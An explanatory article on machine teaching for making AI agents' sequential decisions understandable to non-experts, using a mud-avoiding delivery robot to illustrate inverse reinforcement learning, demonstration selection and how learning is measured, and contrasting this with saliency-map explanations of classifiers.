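# Machine teaching for explaining the sequential decisions of AI agents to non-experts

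## What does a non-expert need to learn about an agent that acts step by step?

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, have applied machine teaching to agents. These are robots and programs that carry out a task as a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation the agent faces next. An algorithm acts as the teacher and selects a few examples of the agent at work. A person who sees these examples should then be able to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

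An agent's step-by-step behaviour is hard to understand one action at a time. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out that each choice must take into account the future states it could lead to and what those states mean for the agent's objective. A robot that turns away from its destination may be avoiding an obstacle or heading to a charging station, and an onlooker who sees only the turn cannot tell which.

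### Who the learners are

A non-expert here is someone who uses an agent, works beside it or is affected by what it does, but has no training in how its designers built it. Most non-experts in the research literature have a practical decision to make. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes a first responder who works with a rescue robot and needs to know whether it will cross uneven ground to reach a victim by the shortest route or go around to avoid an accident. In *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024), a responder has a drone that can put out fires or hand out first-aid kits. The drone works out its own sequence of actions, but the responder chooses its tasks and has to understand its limits before the emergency starts.

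The owner of a new robot vacuum has to decide how much of the floor to clear. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives this example alongside that of an engineer certifying a delivery robot, who is not a layperson but has much the same question about how the robot balances efficiency and safety. Workers on a construction site could coordinate better with a delivery robot if they knew when it would drive through mud and when it would take the long way round. A passenger in a self-driving car may have nothing to decide. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that must change lanes quickly before a right turn and brakes hard to slot in behind another vehicle. This may frighten passengers unless they know that the car puts safety well above speed and so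 expect it.

All of these people need to predict what the agent will do, including in situations they have never watched it handle. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use "transparency" to mean both understandability and predictability, and regard it as key to proper use. People start predicting before they receive any instruction, using a mental model, an internal picture of how the agent behaves and why, formed from whatever they have seen or assumed. One user of the rescue robot might suppose that it does the nearest task first, and another that it fetches the patient first because it is driving an ambulance. Qian and Unhelkar warn that without help such models can be slow to form and inaccurate, and that people then misuse the agent or stop using it.

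### A delivery robot

Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that delivers a package across a grid. Some cells contain mud, and there may be a charging station. The task is always to deliver the package, and three numbers determine the route: −3 for going through mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for every action.

Suppose a patch of mud lies on the direct path and going round it takes two extra actions. The detour would lower the robot's total reward by 2 and the mud would lower it by 3, so the robot goes round. If a second patch widens the obstacle so that going round takes four extra actions, the detour would lower the reward by 4, so the robot drives through the mud. Similarly, visiting the charging station raises the total reward by 1.5 if it adds two actions to the route, but lowers it by 0.5 if it adds four.

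Researchers usually describe a step-by-step decision task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the agent can be in | The robot's cell, whether it has the package, whether it has recharged |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Move up, down, left or right; pick up or drop the package |
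| Transition probabilities | The chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state | No chance involved: a move to the right puts the robot one cell to the right, unless a wall is in the way |
| Reward function | The score the agent receives at each step | −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging, −1 for the action itself |
| Discount factor | A number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones | At 1, the sums above hold exactly |

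A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. When the robot starts in some cell and follows its policy, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that a teacher shows to a learner. An optimal policy collects the largest expected total of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

The reward function in the delivery task is a weighted sum of features:

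R = (−3 × went through mud) + (3.5 × recharged) + (−1 × took an action)

Each feature is 1 if the event happens in that step and 0 otherwise. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes rewards of this form for tasks such as driving, where a designer may know which things matter but find it difficult to specify the trade-offs between them. Only the proportions among the weights affect behaviour. Weights of −6, +7 and −2 would produce the same routes, so an observer can learn only the robot's trade-offs, meaning how many steps it will take to stay out of mud or to reach a charger.

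Lee and colleagues assume that the learner already knows everything in the table except the weights. This is a strong assumption, because it means the learner can see which cells are muddy, knows that mud might matter, and knows how the robot can move.

### Why ordinary watching teaches little

Working out the weights from behaviour is a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring the reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and finds a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for IRL. Computer scientists developed IRL so that machines could learn from people, but in machine teaching for agents, a person infers the agent's reward function from its behaviour.

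Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, describes what someone could conclude from the robot's first detour. The robot makes no pointless moves, so each action must carry a penalty. It took two extra actions to avoid the mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least twice the penalty for an action. The detour puts no upper limit on the mud penalty, and a sensible observer might well expect the robot to go around the wider obstacle too. Seeing it drive through instead shows that the mud penalty is at most four times the penalty for an action.

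Even careful inference rarely identifies a single reward function. Arora and Doshi explain that a handful of trajectories is usually compatible with many reward functions, including a degenerate one that gives zero for everything and so makes any behaviour optimal. More demonstrations narrow the range only if they include situations where the remaining reward functions would lead to different behaviour. For example, on a grid without mud, the robot takes the shortest path whether the penalty for mud is 3, 30 or zero, so a person could watch a hundred such deliveries without learning anything about the penalty.

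Driving has the same problem. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with no other cars nearby, which stays in its lane at the speed limit regardless of how it trades off efficiency against distance from other vehicles. A cautious car and an aggressive one therefore look identical. When the car has to merge and another vehicle is in the way, an aggressive car may speed up and cut in front, while a cautious one would brake and merge behind it. A passenger who has ridden mostly on quiet roads has seen a lot of the car's driving, but very little that helps them anticipate when it will brake hard.

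People improve their mental models of an agent by watching it, even without being taught, though Huang and colleagues note that this may take a long time. Qian and Unhelkar observe that designers typically have the agent maximise a reward, such as a short completion time, that does not depend on whether anyone can follow what the agent is doing, so any informative route it takes is incidental.

### The policy and the objective

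A person might learn two things from the demonstrations. One is the agent's policy, or what it does in each state. The other is its objective, or the trade-offs it makes, which the reward function expresses in numbers.

Qian and Unhelkar measure knowledge of the policy as the share of all states in which the person would predict the agent's action correctly, so a score of 1 means an accurate mental model. The measure is clear, but even a toy problem has many states. A six-by-six grid has 36 positions, and recording whether the robot has the package and whether it has recharged raises the total to 144 states. Moving a patch of mud can change the correct action in many of these states, but the three weights stay the same on every grid.

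The main argument for teaching an agent's objective is that it transfers to new situations. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). According to Arora and Doshi, a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, since there may be no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward function still applies and can be used to work out a new policy. People reason like this about one another. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sees a new employee arrive on time every day, concludes that the employee values punctuality, and expects the same at future work events.

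To predict what an agent will do, a person must know its objective and also work out which behaviour would serve that objective in a given situation, a step that researchers call planning. For the delivery robot, this means comparing two small sums. Planning gets much harder when there are many features, or when features are hard to define, such as a driver's aggressiveness. Lee and colleagues doubt that people could reliably derive the best behaviour from a list of numbers.

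A non-expert does not need to know the exact numbers in the agent's reward function. Huang and colleagues ask only for an implicit grasp of the trade-offs, enough to anticipate what the agent will do. For the delivery robot, crossing a patch of mud carries a penalty equal to three actions. Detours between two given cells on a grid always add an even number of moves, so anyone who puts the penalty between two and four actions will predict correctly whether the robot crosses a single patch or goes round it. Mistakes appear in less common layouts. If there are three patches in a row and the detour adds eight actions, someone who puts the penalty at 2.5 per patch expects the robot to drive through, for a total of 7.5. The robot's actual total would be 9, so it goes round. How precisely a person has to know the objective therefore depends on the situations in which they will have to predict the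 agent's behavior.

Teaching the objective also assumes that the agent pursues one consistently. Qian and Unhelkar don't assume this, because a programmer may have written the policy by hand, or the agent may have learned it imperfectly. Their simulated rescue robot follows a preset order of priorities that a first responder could learn directly: put out the fire, clear the debris, pick up the patient, and visit the hospital, while avoiding the pond throughout.

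People may not look for an objective when they watch an agent. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) distinguishes two ways people might predict an agent's actions from examples. They may infer the reward function and plan from it, which resembles inverse reinforcement learning, or they may recall a similar state and expect the same action without considering a goal, which resembles imitation learning. Suppose two people watch a robot go round a patch of mud. One predicts by similarity, and the other infers that crossing mud carries a very large penalty, so both expect the robot to go round a wider patch too. If it would in fact cross the wider patch, they are wrong for different reasons, and the best example for correcting one may not be the best for correcting the other.

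### Teaching as a choice of examples

Machine teaching starts from the problem that an agent's designers have information about it in a file but cannot copy that information into a person's mind. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist knows where the boundaries between the categories lie but cannot transfer them directly to the students, and so picks rock samples from which the students can work them out.

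The set-up has five parts. The teacher is an algorithm with access to the agent's policy and, if it has one, its reward function. The learner is the non-expert. The target is what the learner should come to know, such as that the delivery robot will take two extra steps to avoid mud but not four. The instructions are what the teacher may give the learner, mainly demonstrations, but also single states with their actions, tests with feedback, or sentences. The budget limits the number of instructions, since a person is unlikely to watch thousands of deliveries. Lage and colleagues define the problem for policies as choosing a fixed number of examples so that the policy the learner reconstructs from them is as close as possible to the agent's own.

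Zhu and colleagues show how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, using a much simpler target, a cut-off point between 0 and 1. The learner sees numbers labelled by which side of the cut-off they fall on. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn numbers to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs around 10, by halving the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, one just below the cut-off and one just above. The robot's two demonstrations, the short detour and the drive through the mud, similarly set lower and upper bounds on the penalty for mud.

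The term "machine teaching" covers more than explaining an agent's decisions to people. A person who selects documents to train a text classifier is also doing machine teaching in Zhu and colleagues' sense, with the human as teacher and the machine as learner. An algorithm can also train people to teach robots better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) coached novices in scoring a robot arm's movements, and the error in what the arm learned from eight of their scores fell by 89% on the skill they had practised.

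The choice of examples depends on how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who has to find the slope of a straight line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner that fits the data exactly. A learner biased towards small slopes will infer too shallow a slope from the same point, and the teacher can correct for this only by placing the point off the line, by an amount that depends on the strength of the bias. The teacher can look up that strength if the learner is software, but for a person, such as a first responder or a passenger, it has to rely on a learner model, a mathematical guess at how the person revises their beliefs after each example.

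## How does this differ from explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model?

Much of explainable AI deals with single predictions. When a machine-learning model makes a diagnosis from an X-ray, for example, the explanation identifies the parts of the image that led to the diagnosis. Machine teaching for agents has to prepare a person for a long series of future actions.

### Explaining one prediction

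Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* describes a 63-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with a cough. An AI assistant analyzes his chest X-ray and correctly suggests pneumonia in the upper lobe of the right lung. A doctor deciding whether to accept the suggestion may want to know which part of the X-ray it was based on.

A common tool for this is a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the areas of an image that most influenced the output. Colour over the upper right lung would suggest that the program used the same evidence as a doctor, while colour over the shoulder would suggest that it relied on something irrelevant.

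One way to compute a heat map is to work out how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a label c and an image x, the map is

Sal_c(x) = ∂F_c(x) / ∂x

where F_c(x) is the score that the model gives the label. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out that such a map does not distinguish pixels that support the label from pixels that count against it. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works with patterns that the network has detected in the image. It weights each pattern by its effect on the score and colours the places where the heavily weighted patterns occur. Other methods blur one part of the image at a time and record what happens to the output. If blurring the upper right lung cuts the probability of pneumonia from 90% to 20%, and blurring the heart leaves it at 90%, the map colours the lung.

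Heat maps are a form of feature attribution, which gives each feature of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes two methods that work on any kind of input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. This linear model, called a local surrogate, approximates the complex model around that one input, and its weights show how much each feature matters there. SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a coalition with what the coalition would lose without them, where the members are the features and the output is what they produce together.

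These explanations can be wrong about where the evidence lies. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heat maps with a human benchmark and found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of that benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

### When the output is one action in a chain

The same methods can explain an agent's action, because a policy also turns an input, the current state, into an output. Saulières counts 32 works that apply saliency maps to agents trained by reinforcement learning and 15 that apply LIME or SHAP. In one example, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man moves right. The saliency map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to her right, but not the symbol for a remaining life.

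A map like this shows what the agent responded to, but not what it stood to gain or lose. Suppose the delivery robot is directly in front of a patch of mud, with a second patch above the first and the edge of the grid below. Going round both patches takes four extra actions, which is worse than the penalty of 3 for mud, so the robot drives straight on. A method that removes one patch at a time would find that the patch in front makes no difference, since the robot would drive straight on without it too. Without the upper patch, the detour would take only two extra actions and the robot would turn. The map therefore highlights the patch the robot never touches and leaves out the one it drives through. This is correct, but few people would work out from it that the upper patch makes the detour too long.

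Some explanations of single actions do take future rewards into account. Reward decomposition splits the future reward an agent expects from an action into types, so that a person can compare two actions on each type. When the robot faces a single patch of mud, the expected reward for going round is 3 higher than for driving on when counting mud, and 2 lower when counting steps. A person could use these figures to predict the robot's choice at other patches. In a busier environment, each figure combines rewards from many later events, so it is harder to apply to other situations.

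Saulières sorts research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents by what the explanation is about: 176 works cover the policy as a whole, 90 cover single actions and only 13 cover a particular sequence of actions. Saulières suspects this imbalance comes from research on classifiers (models that assign labels to inputs), where there is only a single decision or the whole model to explain.

Teaching by demonstration is a small part of this field. Half of the policy-level works build a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, either to replace an opaque policy or to imitate one. Another 29 works summarise the policy, 13 of them with sequences of behaviour. Saulières puts the work of Huang, Lage and their colleagues among those 13.

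### Describing behaviour in advance

A doctor can look at a heat map after the program makes its suggestion and before treating the patient, but a passenger has no time to review an explanation between a car's decision to brake and the braking. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) therefore proposed giving users a summary of what an agent is likely to do before it acts, as a complement to explaining decisions after the fact.

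The summary also has to cover more than one decision. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for prescribing a drug to one patient, while a summary of the strategy shows patients in several conditions and the treatment the agent would choose for each.

Some methods also give an overview of a classifier. SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, selects predictions from different regions of the input space and explains each one. Amir and colleagues argue that it does not carry over to agents because it ignores rewards and how one state leads to another. A set of X-rays can cover the range of lungs that a classifier will encounter, but people learn little about a robot from a selection of its positions unless they also see where its choices lead.

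Amir and colleagues divided the problem into three parts. The first is selecting the states to show. Formally, the summary is either a list of k states, each with the agent's action in that state, or the shortest such list that guarantees some property, such as coverage of the state space. The second is representing these states in terms the user understands. A rescue robot may work from raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks about a map and the risk of collapse in each area. The third is designing an interface, which might show video clips of a robot or charts for an investment agent, and which lets users ask about situations the summary left out.

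The 2018 proposal offered two ways to select states. One uses the agent's own calculations to find states where a wrong action could be catastrophic or where the agent is unsure. The other relies on human judgement. People program their own strategies into a skeleton agent, and the distinctions they write into the code indicate which situations they consider important. The 2019 article added machine teaching as a third way.

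When the goal is teaching, the designer first decides what the person must be able to do afterwards, then looks for instructions that will get them there. An operator choosing between two rescue robots needs to see situations in which the robots would act differently. An operator who already has a robot and wants to know its blind spots needs to see the situations where a mistake would do the most damage. The two operators need different summaries even if they are asking about the same robot. A standard heat map, by contrast, depends only on the model and the image, so it is the same for everyone who looks at it.

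The weak point of this approach is the learner model. Amir and colleagues suggest either choosing summaries that work for several kinds of learner or testing how each user extrapolates from simple summaries.

### Teaching people about image classifiers

Teaching does not require an agent that acts over time. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used it to help people predict what an image classifier would say, including when it was wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a barn "flagpole". A program looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead a simulated learner to say "flagpole" as well. It selects a set of examples {τ} with probability

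P_T({τ} | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, {τ})

where d\* is the picture, y\* is the classifier's label for it, and f_L is the probability that the simulated learner gives this label after seeing the examples. The simulated learner was an image-recognition network much like the classifier itself.

Participants saw a picture and two possible labels, and guessed which label the classifier had chosen. The experiment included twice as many classifier errors as correct answers. The 66 people who saw well-chosen examples together with heat maps answered correctly 55.0% of the time, against 49.8% for the 76 who saw neither. The group with examples and heat maps did better when the classifier was wrong (44.0% against 32.5%) and worse when it was correct (78.9% against 85.3%).

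Heat maps helped people notice the classifier's errors but also made them doubt its correct answers. Examples that the program had selected as helpful worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Overall, people did no better with examples than without them. The simulated learner therefore helped predict people's responses for only some of the pictures.

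Yang and colleagues also showed that machine teaching can produce a heat map. If a program treats each pixel as an example and weights each one by how likely it is to lead the simulated learner to the classifier's label, the result is mathematically equivalent to an existing heat-map method. Whether an explanation counts as attribution or teaching therefore depends more on whether its designer has modelled the person who will see it than on what it looks like.

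The simulated learner in this experiment was the same for everyone. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) tried to adapt the examples to what a person already knows. Their program first finds the visual concepts that the classifier relies on, such as colour and shape. It then asks the person to label some images and uses the labels to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well they use each concept. Someone who goes by colour alone would not distinguish a red cube from a red cylinder, so the program would select examples that highlight shape.

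The selection rule comes from research in educational psychology, which suggests that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about. For each image, the program estimates how likely the person is to choose the classifier's label before and after they see a heat map. It selects the images where this probability falls the most.

Rong and colleagues tested the method with 100 people, half of whom saw examples chosen by Yang and colleagues' method instead. Each person studied 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 images. Accuracy on road signs was 11.5% higher with the new method (p = 0.007), but accuracy on birds did not differ significantly. Everyone had first studied two of the four categories, so that they would think like a simulated user the researchers had defined in advance, and then saw examples chosen for that user rather than for them individually.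 The result supports choosing examples for a particular gap in knowledge, but does not show whether the program can find the gap in a real person.

Predicting an agent also requires more of the learner than predicting a classifier. A person can anticipate a label by comparing a new image with the examples, but to anticipate a robot's route, they may also have to plan.

### Measuring what a person has learned

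The natural way to test teaching is to give the person a task they could not do before. Research on explanation uses a wider range of measures, some of which involve no task.

| Measure | What it involves | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | The person predicts what the agent will do in an unseen situation | Drawing the robot's route on a new grid |
| Regret | The researcher calculates the reward that the agent would lose by following the person's prediction | Comparing the drawn route with the best one |
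| Ranking of priorities | The person puts the agent's concerns in order | Saying whether mud is worse for the robot than an extra step |
| Joint performance | The person works with the agent | Timing the work on a site that the robot supplies |
| Fidelity | The researcher checks the explanation against the model | Checking that the highlighted mud really affected the route |
| User satisfaction | The person rates the explanation | Saying how helpful the demonstrations were |

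Fidelity in this sense is necessary because an explanation that misdescribes the model will teach the wrong thing. But a researcher can measure it without involving a user, so it does not show whether anyone has learned anything. Yang and colleagues, however, use "fidelity" to mean the agreement between a person's predictions and the classifier's decisions, so their figures above belong under prediction.

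People can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't inform them. Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a program that classifies chest X-rays, at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the program had classified correctly, so the rating is little evidence of whether a clinician could tell when the program was about to make a mistake.

An explanation can also lead people to trust wrong advice. Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that physicians trusted AI advice more when the explanation marked an area of the X-ray than when it showed similar past cases, whether or not the advice was correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), even correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong.

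The same answer can score differently on action prediction and regret. On an open grid, the robot may have several equally short routes. A person who picks a different one from the robot gets some actions wrong but has zero regret. Regret also distinguishes small misunderstandings from large ones. Suppose the robot would incur a penalty of 9 for crossing three patches of mud in a row. Predicting that it will drive through has a regret of 1 if the detour adds eight actions, but 7 if the detour adds only two.

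Asking people to rank the agent's priorities is quick, but the answers are coarse. One person might think that mud is as bad for the robot as one and a half steps, and another that it is as bad as ten. Both would correctly say that mud is worse than a step. But the first would wrongly expect the robot to cross a patch when the detour adds two actions, and the second would wrongly expect it to go round when the detour adds four.

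Joint performance is closest to what most users need. Amir and colleagues suggest measuring how long a human–robot team takes to finish a task and how much of the time both are working at once. These measures also depend on the person's skill at the task, so a good explanation may have only a small effect on them. Amir and colleagues also recommend measuring people's mental effort and confidence, and checking whether people are more confident when they are right.

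Many researchers do not test their explanations on people. Of the 238 works that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 include a user study.

### Prediction and understanding

Someone who knows nothing about an AI system can still predict its answers well, so good predictions do not prove understanding. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who received no explanation mostly assumed that the classifier would label a picture as they would. They therefore predicted its correct answers well but not its mistakes. If a classifier is right nine times out of ten, a person who always recognises the picture and expects the classifier to label it correctly will predict 90% of its answers.

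The share of cases that the classifier gets right can even reverse a test's result. Suppose the success rates from that experiment held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. People without explanations would correctly predict about 80% of its answers, and people with them about 75%. At these rates, explanations improve overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time. They may still be useful above that level, because missing an error often harms a user more than doubting a correct answer. A single accuracy score would not show this benefit, so researchers need to report results separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect answers.

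Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried to separate what participants knew about the AI from their own opinion of the image. Seven radiology residents and a medical student first diagnosed X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They then saw four examples of the AI's past decisions and a heat map of the current X-ray, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average, they predicted 6 out of 8 correctly. The AI's decision helped explain their predictions even after the researchers controlled for the participants' own diagnoses.

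This is better evidence than a raw score, but it comes from eight people and has no comparison group. The heat map also showed the pixel-by-pixel probabilities from which the AI calculates its diagnosis, so participants may have read much of the answer off the map without learning how the AI would treat other X-rays.

A person can also understand the robot's trade-offs but predict its behavior poorly because they plan the wrong route. Amir and colleagues cite research showing that people have a limited ability to "run" their mental models to predict what a system will do. A wrong prediction therefore does not show whether the person misunderstood the agent's objective or planned badly.

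For many users, prediction is still the right goal. A worker who knows when the robot will cross mud can plan around it, whatever else they believe about how the robot works. If a mistaken belief affects users' predictions, researchers can detect it by testing them on situations where it leads to a wrong prediction, such as a wide patch of mud for someone who thinks the robot cannot enter mud.

Other users need to know the reason for a decision even if they could have predicted it. Folke and colleagues also asked participants whether they would certify the AI for similar images. Participants said yes in 46 of the 64 cases where the AI was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In a few cases they agreed with the diagnosis but still refused to certify the AI, often because the heat map suggested it had focused on the wrong part of the image. A test that scored only their predictions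 of the diagnosis would have missed this concern.

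## How does a teaching algorithm choose which demonstrations to show?

Once a designer has decided what a person should be able to predict, choosing the demonstrations becomes an optimisation problem. Most of the research has gone into making the search for a good set fast enough to use.

### The optimisation problem

Zhu and colleagues describe machine teaching as a trade-off between the effort of teaching and the quality of what the learner ends up with. One version of the problem looks for the cheapest lesson that is good enough:

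minimise Cost(D) subject to Risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = Learn(D)

D is the set of examples, Learn is the learner model, and θ̂ is what the learner concludes from the examples. Risk measures how far θ̂ falls short of the target, and ε is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept. If ε is zero, the learner has to get everything right. Alternatively, the teacher can fix a budget for the lesson and minimize the risk within it.

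The teaching cost is usually the number of examples, but Zhu and colleagues suggest it could also include how hard each example is for a person to absorb. Brown and Niekum (2019) note in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some demonstrations may be more expensive or dangerous to give than others. For example, repeated hard braking is safe in a simulated car but could injure passengers in a real one.

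For policies, Lage and colleagues use the version with a fixed budget, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for whole demonstrations:

choose D to maximise ρ(π̂(D, M), π\*) subject to |D| = n

Here π\* is the agent's policy, M is the learner model, π̂ is the policy that the model reconstructs from the demonstrations in D, and n is the number of demonstrations. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. It could be the share of states in which they give the same action, or it could give more weight to mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

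These formulas are hard to solve because the teacher has to run the learner model on every candidate lesson to evaluate it. The delivery task that Lee and colleagues used in 2021 has 25,600 possible demonstrations, which make about 2.8 trillion different lessons of three demonstrations each. The teacher would have to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for every lesson. Zhu and colleagues point out that even simple teaching problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly.

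### How few examples could be enough?

A target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that singles it out. Suppose a learner knows that crossing a patch of mud is as bad for the delivery robot as taking one, three or five actions, but doesn't know which number is right. The teacher can show the robot facing a patch that takes two extra actions to avoid, or one that takes four.

If the true penalty is five, one demonstration is enough. The robot takes the four-action detour, which it would not do at a penalty of one or three. One demonstration is also enough for a penalty of one, because only then would the robot drive through the mud to avoid a two-action detour. A penalty of three takes two demonstrations. In one, the robot takes the two-action detour, which rules out a penalty of one. In the other, it drives through the mud to avoid the four-action detour, which rules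 out five. The teaching dimension is therefore 1 for penalties of one and five, and 2 for a penalty of three.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on what the learner considers possible. Someone who has already ruled out a penalty of five needs only one demonstration to learn that the penalty is three. How the learner generalises matters too. Zhu and colleagues describe a program that separates two categories with a flat boundary, always placed midway between the nearest examples from each. Two well-placed examples teach it the right boundary, however many dimensions the data have. A learner that allowed any boundary between those two examples would need more.

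Teaching dimension requires the learner to identify the target exactly, and no set of demonstrations can do this for a reward function, since rescaling the weights leaves behaviour unchanged. Brown and Niekum therefore judge the learner by the behaviour that follows from the weights it has inferred:

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\* · (μ(π\*) − μ(π̂))

The agent's true weights are w\*, the learner's are ŵ, and π̂ is the best policy under ŵ. The vector μ lists how much of each feature a policy collects, such as how many patches of mud the robot crosses and how many actions it takes. The loss is the learner's regret averaged over starting positions, so it is zero when the learner's weights are wrong but still lead to the right behaviour.

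*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* states the same requirement without a tolerance. The teacher must find the least demanding demonstrations that lead the learner to a reward function with the same optimal policy as the true one. To do this, the teacher has to know both the true reward function and how the learner infers a reward function from demonstrations. The algorithms below assume exact inverse reinforcement learning, but people infer only approximately.

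### From a demonstration to a bound

Every demonstration implies that the agent preferred what it did to what it could have done instead. If the robot maximises its reward, its own route must score at least as high as any alternative from the same starting point:

w · μ(robot's route) ≥ w · μ(alternative route)

or, after moving everything to one side,

w · (μ(robot's route) − μ(alternative route)) ≥ 0

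In general, μ is an expected total with later events discounted. The delivery task involves no chance and has a discount factor of 1, so μ is a simple count. The weights are w_mud, w_recharge and w_action.

When the robot goes round a patch of mud, it crosses one fewer patch than on the direct route and takes two more actions, so the inequality becomes −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. With w_action set to −1, this gives w_mud ≤ −2, meaning that crossing a patch of mud is at least as bad as taking two extra actions. The same arithmetic works for the other choices.

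| What the robot does | Difference in counts (mud, recharge, actions) | Bound when w_action = −1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round one patch, adding 2 actions | (−1, 0, +2) | w_mud ≤ −2 | Mud is at least as bad as 2 actions |
| Crosses one patch instead of adding 4 actions | (+1, 0, −4) | w_mud ≥ −4 | Mud is at most as bad as 4 actions |
| Adds 2 actions to visit the charger | (0, +1, +2) | w_recharge ≥ 2 | Recharging is worth at least 2 actions |
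| Passes up a charger that would add 4 actions | (0, −1, −4) | w_recharge ≤ 4 | Recharging is worth at most 4 actions |

The true weights, −3 and 3.5, satisfy all four bounds.

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality from a demonstration form its behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which the demonstration is optimal. A whole policy also has such a class, which Ng and Russell derived by comparing the agent's action in each state with every other action available there.

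The information in a demonstration thus depends on the alternatives the learner compares it with. In Ng and Russell's derivation, an alternative changes a single action and then follows the agent's own policy. Lee and colleagues later replaced these alternatives with the routes a person would be likely to expect. In their 2021 version of the delivery task, the robot earned 26 for a completed delivery, but it could also give up and leave the grid. From a demonstration of a ten-move delivery, a learner could therefore infer that a delivery was worth at least ten actions. Without the option to leave, the learner could have inferred nothing about the value of a delivery from the same ten moves.

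The starting position matters just as much. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of five white cells and one grey cell, which is in the middle of the top row. The agent heads for the top left corner. From the top right corner, it goes down and around through three white cells to avoid the grey one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this shows that the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one (3 times without discounting). An observer can learn everything about the agent's policy on that grid from this one demonstration. From another cell, where a white route and a route through the grey cell are equally short, the agent takes the white one. From this demonstration alone, an observer can conclude that grey is no better than white, but the two might be equally bad.

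### Measuring how much a demonstration rules out

A teacher could compare demonstrations by the size of the space of weights that remain consistent with them. The teacher would first have to fix the scale of the weights, because otherwise that space would extend to infinity and have no finite size.

Setting w_action to −1 is the easiest way to do this by hand, but it assumes that actions carry a penalty. Lee and colleagues instead require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which turns −3, 3.5 and −1 into roughly −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21. This also excludes the all-zero reward function. With three features, the possible weights lie on the surface of a sphere, and each bound removes part of that surface. A smaller remaining area means that a learner who draws every valid inference has learned more from the demonstration.

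A learner who knows only that actions carry a penalty has half the sphere left. Seeing the agent take a two-action detour around mud reduces this to about 7%. If the learner instead first saw the agent cross a patch rather than take a four-action detour, 46% would remain, because mud could still be harmless or even welcome. That demonstration is more useful after the two-action detour, when it halves the remaining area from about 7% to 3.5%.

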